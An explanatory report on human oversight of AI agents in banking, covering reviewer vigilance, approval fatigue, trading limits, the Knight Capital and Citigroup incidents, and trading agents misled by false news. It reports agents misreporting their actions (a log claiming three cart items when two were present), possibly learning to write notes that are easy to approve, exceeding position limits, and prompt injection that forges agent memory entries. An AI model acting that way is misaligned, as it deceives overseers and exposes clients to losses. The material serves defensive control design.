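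Better agents also make errors rarer, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which human inspectors disproportionately missed rare targets. An investigator who spends 20 minutes on each alert reads 24 in an eight-hour day. She sees an error about every two days if the agent gets one alert in 50 wrong, but only about every eight weeks if it gets one in 1,000 wrong. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who conclude that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

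People also miss mistakes when they have too many actions to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt said too little about what the action would do. Of 16 people questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Bank staff usually can't switch off an approval step, but someone with sixty cases to clear by five o'clock can still click through it without reading carefully.

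### Explanations that persuade

In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, having the AI explain itself made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps. In the first, participants asked what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

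For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but for a bank, faster review does not make up for greater confidence in wrong answers.

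Explanations may work better if people find out afterwards whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When studies gave explanations without this feedback, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback they did better (g = 0.30), although the plausible range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes a loss. None of the experiments compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If the effect is real, it favours work where people soon learn the correct answer. A clerk who approves a refund for a duplicate fee can learn within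 a day that there was no duplicate, whereas an investigator may never learn that she closed a real laundering case.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision needs. It builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. For example, an investigator who only reads the agent's case notes stops searching company registers herself, so she gets worse at spotting a bad search and approves case closures more readily. If developers then count her approvals as successes and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write notes that are easy to approve, and she would still sign every closure but have little influence on it.

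Skill seems to affect how many mistakes people catch. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. The researchers found no link between how much experience people had with agents and how many defects they fixed. If agents quickly eroded people's skill, heavy users should have done worse, but a single session with 36 people could easily miss a slow decline. The paper describes the training loop only as a possibility.

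The paper also answers some objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper's reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often several steps deep. Another objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need no oversight, which the paper calls an assumption about the future. This objection is stronger than the paper allows, because the results on people and AI working together include many tasks where the AI alone was already more accurate. But a bank can't tell that its agent is reliable enough unless somebody measures the agent's errors independently.

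Several remedies have been proposed, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The cheapest is to have fewer approval gates and put them where they matter. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology chief at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Such costs give firms a motive to cut gates whether or not doing so is safe. Turan's simulation supports giving reviewers less to review, but it had no human participants. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) found that asking people only about risky actions was still an academic idea, although Anthropic's coding agent already has a mode in which the model decides whether to ask.

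A firm could also reward reviewers for correctly refusing approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that firms drop volume targets, reward careful oversight and keep anyone who profits from an approval away from the decision, but it doesn't test these measures. Dell'Acqua offered all his recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, and those with the better AI still did worse than the AI would have done alone. Because everyone had the same offer, his experiment can't show whether the bonus helped.

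A second reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's answer can't be swayed by it. In an example from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, so both miss the same hazard only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). That figure was calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and it holds only if their errors are independent, so the second reviewer should work from the customer's file and not from the agent's note. A blind review takes as long as doing the case from scratch, so a bank would probably keep it for a sample or for the largest cases. A quicker option is to have one reviewer write down her own view before she opens the agent's answer.

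Of these remedies, AI tools that point reviewers to doubtful passages have the best experimental support. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court filings with and without an assistant that cited the relevant passages. Over 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their errors on one requirement, the balance of a debt, by 62%. However, the study did not test how well people check an agent's work.

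Such tools can miss omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions from the papers. A similar tool at Aldermere might flag a wrong company number but miss that the agent never searched the sanctions list. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the study doesn't show how much of a reviewer's time these tools would waste.

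The remaining remedy is to plant test errors in the agent's work, as researchers routinely do to measure how often people catch mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that firms should do the same, and give reviewers who miss the errors a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors might also keep people alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the true drop could be much smaller.

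### How to measure a checkpoint

A bank that sees its staff change fewer of an agent's recommendations, as Lloyds did, can find out why by tracking four things:

- The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes.
- The share of overrides that were right comes from a later, independent look at those cases.
- The time per review comes from the case system's logs.
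- The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds.

The override rate mixes up the agent's quality with the reviewer's:

Override rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

As before, p is the agent's error rate and d is the share of errors the reviewer catches. The new term, f, is the share of correct proposals she rejects. Suppose two banks each review 10,000 case notes, approve 99% of them and never reject a correct one (f = 0).

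| | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 110 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 100 |
| Errors approved | 10 | 900 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 100% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 91% | 10% |

The first two measures are identical, although the second bank approves ninety times as many errors. Checking the overrides is still useful because it exposes a reviewer who rejects one note in a hundred at random to look conscientious. But only the catch rate distinguishes the two banks. Each bank can also use it to estimate how many errors its agent makes. For example, 100 correct overrides divided by a catch rate of 10% gives 1,000 errors.

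That estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and the results for teaching videos show how much the size of an error matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer on short briefs about company earnings, uses mistakes a real draft might contain: a figure from an old quarter, a year-to-date total, another company's number, swapped digits or a margin calculated from the wrong line. A compliance team could do the same with mistakes its agent has made. It would also have to make sure a planted note can never close a real alert.

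Time per review is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, so a steady fall in review time with no change in the approval rate is a reason to investigate. But if the bank sets a minimum time, people can leave the file open while they do something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that any such measure can stop working once it becomes a target, and that the logs can end up being used to monitor staff for other purposes.

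A small test gives only a rough answer. If investigators at Aldermere, the invented bank, catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. The smaller test may be enough to justify keeping the investigators, because reviewing alerts is worth the cost as long as the catch rate is above 20%, and even the low end of its range is 28%.

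## Trade execution: limits and stops that work faster than people

A share order can trade before anyone has time to check it, so Aldermere's staff have to exercise most of their control over the execution agent before it sends its first order.

### From the client's instruction to the exchange

The pension fund's portfolio manager decides to sell 600,000 shares in the pump manufacturer by the end of the day, for no less than £4.60 each. The shares trade at £5, so the order is worth £3 million. A trader at Aldermere enters it in the order management system, the software that records what each client wants. She then chooses a strategy for selling the shares or lets the agent choose one. The common algorithm that follows the day's usual trading pattern aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP):

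VWAP = sum of (price × shares) over all the day's trades / total shares traded

If it works, the client's average price ends up close to everyone else's.

Traders call the client's whole order the *parent order*. Execution code splits it into *child orders*, and a router picks an exchange for each. If the code sends one child order a minute for the seven and a half hours left in the day, it sends 450 child orders of about 1,333 shares each.

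People decide the size, the deadline, the lowest price and often the strategy, but nobody decides on individual child orders. The bank can still check each one, but only with software.

### What each limit stops

Banks use several hard limits, because each stops a different kind of error:

- **Maximum order value and size** block an order for too much money or too many shares. They stop typing errors such as extra zeros.
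- **A price collar** blocks an order priced too far from a reference price, such as an offer to sell at 50p when the shares trade at £5.
- **Position and credit limits** cap the total that a client, a desk or the whole bank can have at risk. They stop a series of acceptable orders from adding up to an unacceptable total.
- **A message-rate limit** caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a program can send in a given time. It stops a program that is stuck in a loop.
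- **A duplicate-order check** blocks an order that matches one the bank has just sent, for example because somebody clicked twice.
- **A kill switch** is the last resort, for errors that nobody foresaw.

Suppose Aldermere's trader types 60,000,000 shares instead of 600,000. The order is now worth £300 million and is ten times the number that normally trade in a day. The table shows what each check would do if no other check had stopped the order. The settings are invented.

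| Check | Setting | What happens to the mistaken order |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value of a parent order | £20 million | Blocked before any shares are sold |
| Maximum size of a parent order | 30% of a normal day's volume (1.8 million shares) | Blocked before any shares are sold |
| Maximum value of a child order | £1 million | Passes, because each child order is worth about £667,000 |
| Duplicate-order check | Identical orders within one second | Passes, because the child orders are a minute apart |
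| Message-rate limit | 50 messages a second | Passes, because the number of orders hasn't changed |
| Client's credit limit | £5 million | Stops at the eighth child order, after sales of about 933,000 shares |
| Price collar | 5% below the price when the order arrived (£4.75) | Stops once the price has fallen by 5% |
| Kill switch | A trader notices and uses it | The rest is cancelled, but the shares already sold stay sold |

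Only the first two checks prevent all the damage. Once the code has split the order, the mistake is harder to detect, because a child order worth £667,000 could be a normal part of another client's order. The credit limit acts after the bank has sold 333,000 shares too many, which somebody then has to buy back. The price collar acts only after the sales have pushed the price down. If the bank measured the 5% from the latest price instead of the price on arrival, the collar would move down with the market and might never stop the order.

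### What the law requires

American and European law both require such limits. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. The rule applies to firms that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits (paragraph (c)(1)(i)), orders outside price or size limits, and orders that look like duplicates (paragraph (c)(1)(ii)). These financial controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" (paragraph (d)), so a customer can't loosen them for its own agent. The rule also requires a review at least once a year and a yearly certification by the chief executive (paragraph (e)).

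The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which opens with a chapter of *General Organisational Requirements*, took effect on 3 January 2018. These are its main provisions on limits and stops:

| Article | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Before it deploys an algorithm, set limits on the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of trading venues |
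| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each one |
| 15(1) | Apply price collars and maximum order values, volumes and message numbers |
| 15(3) | Disable a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on |
| 15(6) | Let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it |
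| 16 | Have both the trader in charge and an independent risk function monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| 17 | Keep checking its risk after trades, and adjust or shut down the algorithm where appropriate |

The five-second limit applies only to the alert, after which staff must act "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. A program that sends 50 orders a second will have sent 250 by the time the alert is due, and will send 3,000 more if a person takes another minute to understand it. The automatic blocks in Article 15 therefore have to contain the damage until somebody can respond.

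The preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), as adopted by the European Commission, explains that different risks need different controls before, during and after a trade. Exchanges provide a second set of controls. They must limit how many orders each member sends per second and have their own kill switch, according to the legal text on the database Better Regulation.

Neither law requires a person to approve each order. Article 5 of the EU regulation requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm and substantial update. This puts people in command of the system, and Article 16 puts others on the loop to monitor it.

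### Knight Capital: no automatic stop

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, SMARS, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

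The old code, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 it installed new code, which reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked.

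When the market opened, customers' orders reached the eighth server and turned on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

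Staff had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, gave no alarm and couldn't stop orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

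The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these positions came from. While the router kept trading, engineers searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg there too.

An automatic link between the $2 million limit and the router would have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have reached its limit in less than a second, and the positions grew by another $148 million for every minute a person spent on the problem. Halting the router would also have interrupted Knight's legitimate business. A more precise control, which the SEC also found missing, would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and could have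 stopped the faulty orders while letting the rest through.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but these checks couldn't catch errors the router itself created. It also had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group. In October 2011, another of its systems had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight fixed that system without asking whether others needed similar protection. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

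### Citigroup: warnings that a trader could override

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm did have to approve an order before it went out, and approved one that contained a mistake. On 2 May 2022 the trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares as a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another one. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

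The trader checked the value in one field on the screen, which showed −58,000,000. A data feed was down, so the system had multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them, called *soft blocks*, but not the rest, called *hard blocks*. One soft block should have shown that the whole basket was too large, but without the data feed it reported only that no total was available. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A final box showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders began to trade less than a minute after the warnings appeared.

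| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled all the orders at 09:10:30, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. It might have lost far more if the VWAP algorithm had not spread the orders over the day. After 14 minutes, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion of shares it had received orders to sell.

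The staff who were supposed to watch the trading didn't stop it. The usual monitoring team was on leave. The desk covering for it was answering clients' questions about the falling market and looking for the cause in the news, and it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, adds that another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

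The main missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concludes that such a block would have prevented the incident. A second control, which suspended trading in a share after a large price move, was too loose because staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the COVID pandemic and never reviewed it. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

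The same trader made the mistake and dismissed the warnings. The trader expected to see 58 million, saw that number and continued. A second person would have been less likely to make the same assumption but, as the experiments on approval prompts showed, might also have clicked through 711 warnings.

### The model chooses and fixed code trades

Knight and Citigroup lost this money without any help from a language model. An agent adds new ways to fail, because it can misread an instruction or believe a false news story. A bank can still use its judgement if it keeps the agent away from the orders themselves:

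1. The agent reads the client's instruction, the market data and the news. It then fills in a short form with a strategy, a start and end time, a share of market volume and a lowest price. Ordinary software rejects any value outside the permitted range.
2. Fixed code, which staff have tested and a named person has authorised, turns the form into child orders. The agent can't edit this code.
3. A separate gateway checks every child order against the hard limits and keeps a running total of the shares sold. The agent has no access to the gateway's settings.
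4. A kill switch stops orders at the gateway, without waiting for the agent to respond.

In response to the news story about the pump manufacturer's lost lawsuit, the agent can raise its share of the day's trading from 10% to 20%, the most Aldermere allows, and finish in about half the time. If the story is false and selling faster lowers the average price by 0.3%, the pension fund loses £9,000. The agent can't sell 60 million shares or accept £3 each, whatever it concludes about the lawsuit.

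The gateway has to come after the execution code to catch its errors, because fixed code can fail too, as Knight's router did. The running total also has to stay in the gateway. Otherwise an agent that cancels one plan and starts another could sell the same shares twice, much as Power Peg kept trading after it lost its counter.

Published designs for trading agents mostly lack these protections. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven came with code, but none of that code enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that closes a position after a set loss) outside the model. The code also couldn't execute orders, so a firm using one of these designs would have to build that part itself.

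Wang and Saxena also simulated a market in which hundreds of agents reacted to a fake headline, each selling its whole position in a single order. Without controls, the price crashed in every run with 400 agents. Adding automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes. Although the market was simulated, the result supports putting controls where the model can't override them. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

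Some agents also choose which shares to buy or sell, and the same limits can do little to improve those choices. The EU regulation's preamble distinguishes between algorithms that make investment decisions and those that only execute them. The FCA's notice defines algorithmic trading broadly, to include any computer algorithm that sets the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. An agent that fills in Aldermere's form would probably count, so the bank couldn't avoid the existing rules by calling it an assistant.

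### Limits that are too wide

One objection to relying on hard limits is that banks set them too high to catch most mistakes. Citigroup had a hard block of $2 billion on each share order in a basket, which let most of the mistaken orders through. After the incident, it lowered this to $250 million and added a $4 billion block on the whole basket. But $4 billion is 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the resulting $580 million basket would not have triggered the $4 billion block.

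Lower limits stop more mistakes but also more legitimate orders. A bank can set two limits to deal with this. A second person has to approve orders between the two, and the software always rejects orders above the higher one. Article 15(6) of the EU regulation supports a similar approach by requiring the risk management function and a designated person to clear any exception.

If the lower limit stopped one order in a thousand at the bigger hypothetical bank, staff would have ten orders to review each hour. That would take one person 20 minutes, whereas reviewing every order would take 334 people.

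The bank can also base limits on what is normal for each share, such as a percentage of its average daily volume. It should give every temporary change an end date, so that a threshold raised in a crisis doesn't stay in place for two years. But no size limit will catch an order of normal size for the wrong company, or a buy order when the client wanted to sell. To catch those mistakes, the bank has to compare its trades with the client's instructions, and it may find them only after the trade.

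### Halts that leave a position open

Stopping can also cost money. Citigroup's basket was meant to hedge part of a client trade that exposed the bank to about $1.1 billion of shares. If a kill switch had stopped all hedging and the market had then fallen by 2%, the bank would have lost about $21 million. That is less than the $48 million it lost through the mistake, but a large enough fall would have cost it more than the mistake did.

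The PRA describes an earlier incident at the same firm in which a block created this problem. In May 2018 staff needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same closing price, so the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares through in time. They found the rejected sale after the market had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

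The usual reply is to plan the halt in advance. Article 14 of the EU regulation requires firms to have other ways to manage their open orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Article 12 lets a firm cancel some orders and leave others, so the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Aldermere could stop the agent from placing new orders, keep existing hedges and have a trader finish the pension fund's sale by hand.

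A bank could also restrict the system to trades that reduce the bank's risk. This works if the bank knows what it owns. Knight's staff had slow, inaccurate reports and couldn't tell where their positions came from, so a program with the same data might have made those positions worse. When the position data is in doubt, stopping all trading is probably safer, even though somebody then has to work out the bank's real position while prices move.

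## Trading decisions: agents that choose what to buy, and their effect on the market

Aldermere's execution agent carries out a decision that the pension fund's portfolio manager has already made. Choosing what to buy or sell leaves more room for human control than placing the orders does. The choice takes judgement, because no rule can determine whether the pump manufacturer is worth £5 a share, and it is made much less often. The manager's one decision to sell led to 450 child orders, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 15 hours. A colleague could review the decision itself in an hour, and a sale that has until the end of the day can usually wait that long.

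Now suppose the pension fund gives the portfolio manager's job to an agent.

### How a trading agent reaches a decision

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple agent of this kind. It starts each round with the current prices and a list of what it owns. It has tools to look up a share's past prices, search the web, read financial news, do arithmetic and place a trade. It reasons and calls tools in a loop until it decides to buy, sell or hold. If it tries to spend more cash than it has, the system rejects the trade and the agent has to reconsider.

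More complex designs give several agents different roles. Analyst agents study accounts, news and prices, researcher agents debate the case, and a trader agent makes the final choice. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, took more than four minutes per decision. That is far too slow to manage child orders (the small orders that make up a large trade), but the delay hardly matters to a fund that holds shares for months.

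A person can control this kind of agent at three points:

- **The mandate** says what the agent may own, how much it may borrow and how much it may lose. The fund's managers set it and seldom change it.
- **The strategy** is the method for choosing trades, such as buying companies that look cheap compared with their profits. An investment committee can approve it before the agent starts and again whenever somebody changes it.
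- **Large trades** can go through an approval gate, while the agent makes smaller ones by itself.

The break-even test from earlier gives a rough size for "large". Suppose that one proposed trade in ten is a mistake, a reviewer catches 30% of the mistakes, and each costs 2% of the trade's value. A review then saves 0.1 × 0.3 × 2% = 0.06% of the value on average. Suppose also that it takes £100 of an analyst's time, and that the price moves against the fund by an average of 0.01% while the agent waits. For a trade worth V, review pays when:

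0.0006 × V > £100 + 0.0001 × V

This is true for any trade above £200,000. Reviewing the £3 million sale of the pump manufacturer would save £1,800 on average and cost £400. The gate also has to add up the day's trades in each share, or the agent could split the £3 million sale into sixteen smaller trades and make them all without approval.

These numbers are invented, and a real fund would struggle to measure them. Whether a purchase makes money depends partly on luck, so the result of one trade is weak evidence of whether the reviewer was right to approve it. A fund needs many trades to judge an agent, and published studies show how hard it is to do so.

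### What the trading studies measured

Fan and colleagues gave six language models the same tools and let them trade in three markets in October and November 2025. The tests on American and Chinese shares ran for just over five weeks, and the cryptocurrency test ran for two.

| Market | Index | Best agent | Worst agent | Agents that beat the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American technology shares | 1.87% | 9.56% | −0.06% | 3 of 6 |
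| Large Chinese shares | 1.65% | 1.31% | −3.86% | None |
| Cryptocurrencies | −14.30% | −12.18% | −18.63% | 1 of 6 |

The best American result came from a model called MiniMax-M2, which beat the index by 7.7 percentage points over five weeks. Its returns had an annual volatility of 25.4%, equivalent to 25.4% × √(28/252), or about 8.5%, over the 28 trading days of the test. Luck could therefore explain much of its lead in such a short test. The paper calls the trading live, but it also describes tools that work in "simulated time", so the agents were probably making pretend trades at real prices. Firms have since moved on to newer models.

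*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents keep to their own risk rules. The researchers work for Hygentra, which builds trading agents, and studied four of the company's agents. From February to August 2026, the agents traded mainly cryptocurrencies and closed 2,627 positions, of which 483 involved real orders and the rest were simulated. For each position, the model declared a stop-loss price, or *stop*.

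Measured as percentages of each trade, 97.5% of total losses fell within the stops the agents had declared. The agents didn't take bigger risks after a loss, as people often do. But the language model only proposed what to trade, in which direction, and where to put the stop and the profit target. Ordinary software opened and closed the positions, so the 97.5% mostly measures how well that software worked. The study had no comparison group of agents without that software.

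Two failures show how much depended on the software. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration change switched off the software's stops and profit targets, so declared stops had no effect. In the other failure, one agent reached seven open positions despite a limit of five, and stayed above the limit for 28 days. A hard limit would have prevented this.

Keeping to the rules also didn't make an agent profitable. One of the four gained 1.14% on an average winning trade and lost 0.92% on an average losing one. To break even, it had to win this share of its trades:

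0.92 / (1.14 + 0.92) = 45%

One agent won 42.5% of its trades. Naja and colleagues calculated that it would still have lost money if every losing trade had closed exactly at its stop-loss price. Across all four agents, the average gain was 0.05% per trade after an assumed fee of 0.09%, so a fee of 0.14% would have wiped it out.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examines crypto projects with real money at stake, but offers little evidence about trading skill. Yu and Sui work for a crypto investment firm and Zhao for a crypto developer. The paper looks closely at ten investment agents, chosen from more than 1,900 crypto projects that advertised AI. Only three actively traded pooled funds. The others gave advice, ran simulations or put money into passive schemes. One developer team told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

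An overlapping group of 11 agent-run funds had more than $30 million in paper gains, while buyers of the projects' digital tokens had lost $191.7 million overall. A token's price depends on hype and on who buys when, so these losses don't show that the agents traded badly. Yu and colleagues also couldn't tell whether an agent or a person was trading, because a public blockchain records every transaction but not which of them started it. This matters more for oversight than the gains and losses. A fund that wants to judge its agent has to keep its own record of who started each trade, or it may credit the agent with its staff's decisions.

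The released code of academic agents can also differ from the published design. Wang and Saxena found that the QuantAgent paper describes a separate risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. They rated seven designs on nine measures, once from the papers and once from the code, and the two ratings agreed in 39 of 63 cases. In most of the other 24, the code scored better, often only because it had no way to place an order. A firm that approves a strategy from its description could therefore be relying on a safeguard that is missing from the code.

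### False news and planted text

Suppose the pension fund's agent reads a report that the pump manufacturer is under investigation for false accounting, and proposes to sell all 600,000 shares. The order is within the size limit, the price is reasonable and the mandate allows the sale, so the order will pass every limit even if the report is false. The person at the approval gate may also miss the error, because the agent's explanation will make sense to anyone who believes the report.

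Wang and Saxena gave three recent language models 108 market situations, three times each. The model always held 300 shares, and in half the situations it saw an unsourced report of an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

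The models also traded on hoaxes that had once moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when shown a version of it. A false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account led DeepSeek and Gemini to sell in at least 96% of cases, but Luna almost always held its shares and responded that the news needed confirmation.

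The researchers got that result after replacing the name "Barack Obama" in the tweet with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. The story was apparently in its training data. A firm that tests its agent on famous hoaxes may therefore learn only that the agent was trained on them.

An attacker can also plant instructions for the agent in a web page or document, which is called *prompt injection*. A filter may catch text that tells an agent to ignore its rules, but false news contains no such instruction. Some agents save notes on past decisions and reread them. In TradingAgents, planted text could forge an entry in these notes, so the agent might still act on a false story after somebody had corrected the original. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated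 crypto markets with four stages of manipulation and concludes that current agents don't genuinely adapt to the market.

Before a large trade based on surprising news, the reviewer should look for confirmation from the company or the regulator, without relying on the agent's summary. Requiring the agent to find a second source before acting would have helped in one of the cases that Fan and colleagues describe, where an agent moved into banks and energy companies because of a single unchecked news report and missed a rise in Chinese shares. But a second outlet may have copied the first. Checking who published the story isn't enough either, because the Emulex release came through a real news wire and the tweet came from a real news agency's account.

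Confirming news takes time, and if the news is true, other investors will sell first. But in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, selling quickly left investors worse off than holding, even when the news was true. After a share lost 8% of its value, 400 agents without controls pushed its price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares.

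### Agents that sell together

A fund can check its own agent's sources and still lose money when other funds' agents act on a false report. Suppose 100 funds each own 60,000 shares in the pump manufacturer, and their agents all read one such report and decide to sell. Each sale is 1% of a normal day's trading, too small for any firm's limits to stop. Together the funds try to sell six million shares, a full day's volume, within a few minutes, but the overseer at each fund sees only one ordinary sale.

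This could happen even if the funds bought their agents from different suppliers. Wang and Saxena found that 14 of the 15 academic designs read news and 12 were built on models from the GPT-4 family. They also cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. In another study they cite, ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows how similar their errors would have to be:

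Equivalent number of independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones when ρ is about 0.68.

Wang and Saxena simulated how such shared reactions could affect the price of one stock. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and bought or sold as often as the real models had in their tests. Other traders bought when the price fell below the stock's true value. A fake headline caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200.

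Some agents also made an ordinary crash worse. With no agents in the market, a large sale by someone else lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell when they were losing money, the price fell by 17.3%. With Gemini agents it fell by 10.8%. With Luna agents it fell by 9.2%, because they didn't react to price changes alone.

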